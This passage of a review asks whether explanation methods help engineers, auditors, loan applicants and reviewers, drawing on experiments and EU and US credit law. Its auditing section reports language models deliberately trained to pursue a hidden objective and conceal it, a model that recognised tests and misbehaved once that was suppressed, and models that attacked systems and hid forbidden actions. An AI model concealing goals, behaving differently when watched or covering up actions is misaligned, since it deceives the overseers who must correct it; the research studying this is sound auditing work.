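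Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works when people don't know about the fault.

The comparison with predictions alone is more favorable to explanations. Without a warning, people who saw heat maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than people who saw only predictions, and they rated the sound model just as highly. The paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant, but it also marks some ratings equal to the control group's, so the marks are hard to interpret. A rating of 3 is a poor basis for rejecting a model, but it might be enough to make an engineer investigate. Participants could only judge the model, so the experiment didn't test an engineer's main advantage, which is the ability to follow up a suspicion.

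The researchers exposed the faulty models without using explanations. They added the stamp, ran the model again and watched the prediction change. An engineer who already suspects the stamp can do the same. She needs an explanation to make her suspect the stamp in the first place, and the methods were weakest at this.

This helps reconcile the results with LIME's earlier success in showing that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is easier to see and name than a blurred background or a scanner type. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes the usual way to test whether explanations help with debugging, in which people see a faulty model's predictions with or without explanations and try to identify the bad reasons behind them.

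Even experts can misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable model to look for common problems, and surveyed 197. They often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

These experiments used image classifiers and tables of data. A language model can misbehave in many more ways, and a developer may want to know whether it has learned to pursue a goal nobody intended. Many attempts to check this start with the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable theme, such as chocolate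 in recipes, and a person or another model labels it by reading the passages that activate it most.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find an objective that other researchers had planted in a language model. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like adding chocolate to recipes, and some were dangerous, like not advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

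Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it by using sparse autoencoders, questioning the model and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps, but the successful teams had both, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

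In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested the effects of different auditing tools. They gave an automated auditor, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same task each time and varied which tools it could use. To succeed, the auditor had to do more than notice odd behaviour; it had to find that the audited model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models.

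Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination of tools. They revealed the model's individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. In earlier work, auditors succeeded with autoencoders trained on the fictitious documents but failed with autoencoders that had never processed them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that the successful autoencoders were mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

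Auditors who could search only the first-stage training data, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately with an ordinary search for "reward model". Auditors who also had the later training data did worse because they assumed the problem was in the later data and spent their time searching it.

The researchers' new tool translates activations into sentences. One language model describes an activation *h* in words, and another tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. They train the pair to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to the original as possible, and measure success by the share of variation it captures:

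FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 if reconstructing the activation from its description is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who used these autoencoders without access to training data found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Without the autoencoders, they found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The relative improvement is large, but auditors using the autoencoders still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

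A low success rate is more tolerable in an automated auditor than in a doctor, because a developer can run the auditor repeatedly. If successes were independent, ten attempts with a 13 per cent success rate would produce at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for ten attempts with a 3 per cent rate. Someone would still have to identify a correct report among the ten.

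That could be difficult because the descriptions are sometimes false. They can mention details that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading, even when the reconstruction score is good. The researchers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was planning. They therefore look for themes that recur across several descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

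Researchers used an explanation tool to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was inferring from slight cues that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. Because they could check the suspicion against the training data, it mattered little whether every description was accurate. Nobody tested whether engineers would have found the examples as quickly without the tool.

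### Looking inside or asking questions

*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test than a single planted objective. It provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an automated investigator that questions a model over several turns before naming its behaviour. Some of the investigator's tools, such as sparse autoencoders, inspect or alter the model's activations. Others work only through the conversation, for example by writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. In a more elaborate version, another language model generates many varied prompts for these conversational techniques.

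Investigators who used the auxiliary model to question the target systematically had the highest success rates, ahead of those who examined its internals. The result may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours, since questioning has an advantage when a behaviour shows up readily in conversation. Even so, it is a reason not to credit a tool with a discovery that an auditor could have made by asking.

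Results also differ between tools that examine a model's internals. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the model's own neurons, which need no second network. It compares each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, and reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. The comparison is practical because a developer usually has both versions. Like most of this work, though, the study depends on faults that researchers planted and on automated help in interpreting the neurons.

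Guo and colleagues applied their method described earlier, which calculates the most anyone could gain from an explanation, to an audit. They trained two small language models on online comments, leaving the toxic comments out of one model's data. The auditor saw a piece of text and up to five of the sparse autoencoder features that mattered most to a model's output, and had to judge whether that model had learned from toxic comments.

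| Features shown | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

With five features, the auditor made about four more correct judgements in every 100 (interval 3 to 5). An ideal auditor would have got almost all the available information from the first three features. The features therefore contained far more information than the auditor used, unlike the highlights on beer reviews, which contained little that readers didn't already know. Guo and colleagues suggest training auditors to use the features better.

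However, the auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model that stood in for people. The gain of 0.04 depends on who reads the features, unlike the calculation of how much information they contain. An engineer might notice the connection Qwen missed between two features, or might misread the labels the way the data scientists misread SHAP charts.

It is also unclear what an explanation adds for a person when an automated auditor does the work. A developer who reads the auditor's report may never see a feature or a translated activation. She would instead have to judge a fluent written argument about what is wrong with the model, and would face the same difficulties that people had with rationales.

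### Judging interpretability by what it achieves

For years, many researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, hoped to reverse-engineer these networks completely. They considered a tool worthwhile if it increased understanding, even if any practical use came later. Leading laboratories have since moved towards a more demanding standard.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of direction in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. But it couldn't conclude from a better score what the autoencoders were good for. It learned more by trying to use them. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle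 unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false.

The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already have a specific question, the team recommends building a dataset to answer it. This matches the experience with hospital stamps, where a direct test was better once someone had a suspicion.

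*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, then trying the simplest methods first. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misbehaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The researchers found the fault by changing the model's internal state and observing its behaviour, so they didn't need to understand a detailed explanation.

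DeepMind's team recognises that a substitute task can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie would get a perfect score on an easy benchmark but miss real deception. The same problem arose when designers chose explanations by how well they helped people guess a model's output.

Anthropic made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the company's team had mainly pursued a full account of how neural networks work, and now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change is partly a response to growing demand from investigators, who want to know why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can catch less by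 reading it. Some of Anthropic's monitoring now relies on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, supports practical tests but objects that researchers define the tasks too vaguely. "Detect whether a model was trained on toxic data" could describe many tasks, depending on what the auditor sees, how the researchers score mistakes and how common toxic training is. If few models have the fault, accuracy can be misleading, as it was with the fraud analysts. Participants also need to know the scoring rule. If they believe missing a fault is much worse than raising a false alarm, they will seem careless to a researcher who counts both equally.

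In Anthropic's audit experiment, the measured benefit of a new tool depended heavily on the scoring. The tool clearly helped auditors find the cause of the model's behaviour, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found, so a developer who wanted a list of behaviours to fix would have gained little. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they thought an earlier version of the rules had undervalued. This change is reasonable if the evidence is sound, but it favours tools that supply such evidence.

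Decision theory can make these choices explicit, but Hullman's approach requires researchers to list the possible states of the world before they score anyone. They can do this when the question is whether a model learned from toxic comments. An auditor with that question already knows what to look for, as did the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned about spurious signals. But an engineer examining a new model has no such list, and a tool that is good at confirming a suspected fault may still be poor at revealing an unknown one.

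## Do explanations help the people a decision is about?

Unlike an engineer, an applicant who has been refused a loan can't run the bank's model again with different inputs. To find out whether a larger income would have got her the loan, she has to earn more and apply again. She therefore depends on the bank's explanation far more than a loan officer or an engineer does.

In theory, explanations are more promising for the person a decision is about than for the ideal decision-maker, who gains nothing from them. She knows her own details but not the model, so almost anything true she learns about it is new to her.

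### What she might want from it

The applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or find recourse, which means learning what to change to get the loan next time. Or she may think that a bank with this much power over her life owes her a reason as a matter of respect.

Researchers could measure contesting by counting how many people get an error corrected, and recourse by counting how many later get the loan. They could measure understanding by asking applicants which facts the bank used. Respect is harder to measure because, although people can report whether they felt respected, a bank could produce that feeling with a kind letter that explained nothing.

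Some advocates defend a right to explanation on practical grounds. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that consumers must always have a right to meaningful explanations of AI decisions that affect them, because without explanations they can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for businesses from Austria's Sozialministerium, likewise defends the right because people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action. Both arguments would be weaker if explanations didn't help people do these things.

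The argument from respect doesn't depend on whether explanations improve outcomes. Courts give reasons even to defendants who don't intend to appeal, and few people would want them to stop if a study found that written reasons made no difference to defendants' lives. Someone who is told why she was refused, rather than only that she was, can respond to the reason, even if only to say it's a bad one.

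Guo and colleagues take the opposite view, that explanations are valuable only to the extent that they improve outcomes in a well-defined task. If a bank must explain its decisions but nobody states the purpose, it can comply by sending any letter that looks like an explanation. The letter might even do harm. If the bank blames low savings when no amount of savings would have helped, the applicant may spend years saving for nothing. The bank could also have spent the money for letters on staff to hear appeals.

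The first two objections are to false or useless explanations, which nobody thinks a bank owes. If the bank's duty is to give the applicant a true explanation she can understand, researchers can test whether it has done so by checking its letter against the model and asking her what she understood. The two sides then disagree only about true explanations that the applicant understands but that change nothing. By Guo and colleagues' standard, these have no value unless knowing the truth counts as an outcome. That seems too strict for a decision that can determine where a person lives, but this is a moral judgement, which experiments can't settle.

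### What the law requires

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The case (C-203/22) involved a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The contract was worth only €10 a month, and her credit score was in fact good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

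According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

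Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that can also cover decisions by a loan officer who relies on an AI's output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The right applies to most systems the Act lists as high-risk, when a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

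Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may do little for loan applicants yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that AI used to assess creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for classifying and controlling such systems to 2 December 2027. It also exempts companies whose systems are already in use by then, unless they significantly change the design. Read literally, a bank could keep its present model and owe its applicants nothing under Article 86 even after 2027. The article also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc expects the article's practical effect to be limited, partly because the GDPR overshadows it.

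For about half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to list the "principal reasons". In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) describe three purposes of these notices: to reveal discrimination, to reveal errors in the applicant's data, and to show her how to succeed next time.

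The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular in 2022 on how this duty applies to decisions based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a second circular, on the sample forms for giving reasons, among the withdrawn documents. Lenders still have the duty because it comes from the Act, which an agency can't repeal by withdrawing guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

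### Reasons that lead nowhere

Many American lenders use SHAP or LIME to choose the reasons in these letters, and list the inputs with the highest scores. Cheon and colleagues invented an example to show how this can fail. It has 160 past borrowers, and the model receives only two facts about each.

| Aged 60 or over | Savings of 60,000 or more | Repaid | Did not repay | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
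| No | No | 10 | 40 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 30 | 10 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 10 | 20 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 30 | Refuse |

The model predicts the more common outcome in each group, so no other model using these two facts could be more accurate on these borrowers.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman with low savings applies. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the average output is 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25, and hers is 0. SHAP divides the difference of −0.25 between her age and her savings. The model refuses everyone over 60 and everyone with low savings, so learning either her age or her savings lowers the expected output to 0. Whichever we learn first therefore accounts for the whole drop. SHAP averages over both orders, so each gets a score of −0.125.

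The lender's letter would list her age and her low savings as equally important reasons. She can't change her age, and the model will still refuse her even if she saves 60,000. Both scores are correct, but neither reason helps her get approved. Cheon and colleagues call such cases "reasons without recourse".

They propose scoring each input by its responsiveness, which is the share of possible changes to that input that would lead to approval:

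μⱼ = (changes to input *j* that lead to approval) ÷ (all possible changes to input *j*)

Someone first has to specify which changes are possible. People can't choose their age, for example, and a person whose account history gets two years longer also gets two years older. The software then lists the possible changes to one application, or a random sample of them if there are too many, and runs each altered version through the model.

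In another invented example, the model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor.

| Possible change | Model's decision |
|---|---|
| Two loans | Approve |
| One loan | Refuse |
| No loans | Approve |
| Add a guarantor | Approve |

The number of loans scores 2/3, the guarantor scores 1 and age scores 0. A lender using this method would tell him about the guarantor and the loans and leave out his age.

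Cheon and colleagues compared the methods on three public datasets of borrowers, listing up to four reasons for each person the model refused. The table gives their results for logistic regression, a simple, widely used type of model.

| Share of refused applicants (%) | FICO data | German data | Kaggle data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No possible change would win approval | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.6 |
| Only a combination of changes would | 36.8 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
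| **A change to one input would** | **41.0** | **74.2** | **72.4** |
| LIME's list includes such an input | 7.3 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| SHAP's list includes such an input | 22.7 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| SHAP's list does, if limited to changeable inputs | 29.7 | 34.9 | 66.9 |

On the FICO data, 77 per cent of SHAP's lists contained no single input that the applicant could change to get the loan. This is partly because 59 per cent of the applicants had no such input. Among the 41 per cent who did, SHAP listed at least one for slightly more than half. That share was nearly three-quarters on the Kaggle data and zero on the German data, where applicants could change only 9 of the 36 inputs. Leaving out the unchangeable inputs helped, but on the German data the lists still contained no useful input for more than half of the applicants who had one.

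Responsiveness lists are designed to include only inputs that can lead to approval, so the fact that they do isn't evidence that they help anyone. The study had no human participants. Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone. An applicant whose income could rise in principle may have no way of raising it, so fewer people could get the loan than the table suggests.

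The method also makes it harder for an applicant to find errors in her file, even as it shows her what she could change. Suppose the bank wrongly records an old default. She can't change her past, so a responsiveness list leaves the default out, whereas SHAP might put it first and lead her to the error. On the FICO data, 59 per cent of refused applicants would get no list. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whom no change could help and alerting developers or regulators instead. That spares these people a futile effort, but it would be hard to reconcile with a law that entitles everyone to the principal reasons. A lender could avoid the conflict by sending two lists, one of the facts that counted against the applicant and one of the changes that would help.

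A letter can't help applicants whom the model would still refuse after any change they could make. The share of such applicants depends on the model. On the FICO data, it rose from 22 to 53 per cent when Cheon and colleagues replaced logistic regression with XGBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees. But no type of model was best on every dataset, so a lender that cares about recourse would have to check its own model before using it.

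### How much, and in which direction?

Even a list of responsive inputs may not tell people what to do. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved her at 66 per cent, refused her at 55 per cent and approved her again at 50 per cent or less. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could have got the loan by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7 per cent of SHAP's and LIME's lists for this model included even one input for which a big enough change in the direction most people would expect was sure to lead to approval.

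A counterfactual explanation gives an amount and a direction, but it can still mislead an applicant who goes beyond that amount. The first applicant could learn that the bank would have approved her at 66 per cent. If she pays off more than she needs to, she may end up at 55 per cent, where the model refuses her, even though the explanation was true. To prevent this, the lender could tell her the full range in which she would be approved, or use a model in which less debt never counts against an applicant.

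### What people do with the explanation

Whether an explanation gives people recourse depends on what they do after reading it. Guo and colleagues show how a researcher could score this. The applicant chooses a new version of her application, and her score is

−(ŷ* − ŷ′)²

where ŷ* is the prediction she wants and ŷ′ is the one she would get. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, a change that works scores 0 and one that fails scores −1. An experimenter could give some people a counterfactual, some a list of SHAP reasons and some only the refusal, then compare their scores. The formula ignores effort, so a fair test would also have to count what each change would cost the applicant.

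Most of the evidence so far comes from people the decision was not about, or concerns how people felt instead of what they did. Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals comes from people who were making decisions, none of whom was trying to reverse one. Hase and Bansal came closer by asking students to predict how a model would respond to an altered case, as an applicant needs to do. LIME, which lenders use for their letters, did not clearly help the students make these predictions.

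The experiment in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* did put its 267 participants in something like the applicant's position, by having them consider a loan approval scenario. Explanations made the information they received seem fairer, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This suggests that applicants would like explanations, but feeling fairly treated isn't always good for them. If the bank has refused someone because of another person's debts, a letter that makes the refusal seem fair could discourage her from challenging it.

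No study appears to have followed real applicants after they received an explanation to see whether they appealed, got their file corrected or were later approved. So nobody knows how many people have got a loan because of the reasons in a refusal letter, although American lenders have been sending such letters for decades.

A lender could test whether better explanations help rejected applicants by randomly assigning them different kinds of explanation. American law rules out a comparison group that gets no reasons. The lender could count how many applicants in each group reported an error, how many errors it corrected and how many applicants got a loan within a year. If 10 per cent of people with an ordinary letter later got a loan, and 12 per cent of people with a better one, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.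 The lender would also have to check whether the new borrowers repaid, because a change that leads a model to approve someone doesn't necessarily make them a safer borrower.

### Can a reviewer recognise discrimination?

An applicant who appeals may get a human reviewer, and advocates hope explanations will help reviewers notice discrimination. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 lay people. Each participant read 14 short biographies, saw an AI's recommendation for each, and decided whether the person described was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task, and software that does it tends to mistake women professors for teachers.

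The AI was right about eight of the biographies. All six of its mistakes followed stereotypes. It mistook three women who were professors for teachers, and three men who were teachers for professors. A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations. The others also saw LIME highlights on the words that had influenced it. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and the other saw them on words associated with gender, such as "she", "husband" and "dance".

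The researchers had trained two models, one on each set of words, so the highlights were faithful in both groups. Because they chose biographies for which both models gave the same recommendations, any difference between the groups came from the explanations.

Neither explanation made people more accurate. They were right 59.5 per cent of the time with no highlights, 56.9 per cent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 per cent with gendered words highlighted, and the differences could easily be due to chance. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related words highlighted. The difference was 4.5 percentage points, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from De-Arteaga's university. But they rejected right recommendations as well as wrong ones, and were no better at telling the two apart.

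The explanations did change who suffered from the mistakes. Without highlights, people mistook female professors for teachers 41.3 per cent of the time and male professors 21.9 per cent of the time, a gap of about 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the gap fell to 9.7 points, because people made this mistake less often about women and more often about men. With job-related words highlighted, the gap grew, and people became less likely to correct the AI when it mistook a male teacher for a professor.

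Schoeffer and colleagues count the smaller gap as an improvement in fairness, but stress that it came from shifting errors from women to men, not from catching more errors. The improvement also depended on the AI's mistakes following stereotypes, which the researchers had arranged. If the AI had treated women and men equally, the same suspicion could have created a gap.

The job-related highlights are more worrying. Participants rated the AI that showed them 3.53 out of 5 for fairness, compared with 2.54 for the AI with gendered highlights, although the two gave identical recommendations. People rejected 52 per cent of recommendations when they considered the AI least fair, and 31 per cent when they considered it most fair. A company could therefore get reviewers to reject fewer recommendations by keeping gendered words out of its explanations. It could do so without lying, because a model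 that never uses such words can still make the same mistakes about women. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could also manipulate the explanations to hide a model's use of gender.

The experiment used lay people and biographies chosen to be hard to classify, so professional recruiters might do better. But they still couldn't tell from an explanation of one decision how often the model makes the same mistake about other people. A bank that wants to know whether its model discriminates can compare the model's error rates for women and men without explaining any refusal. Cheon and colleagues likewise recommend audits for finding discrimination and would use explanations for recourse.
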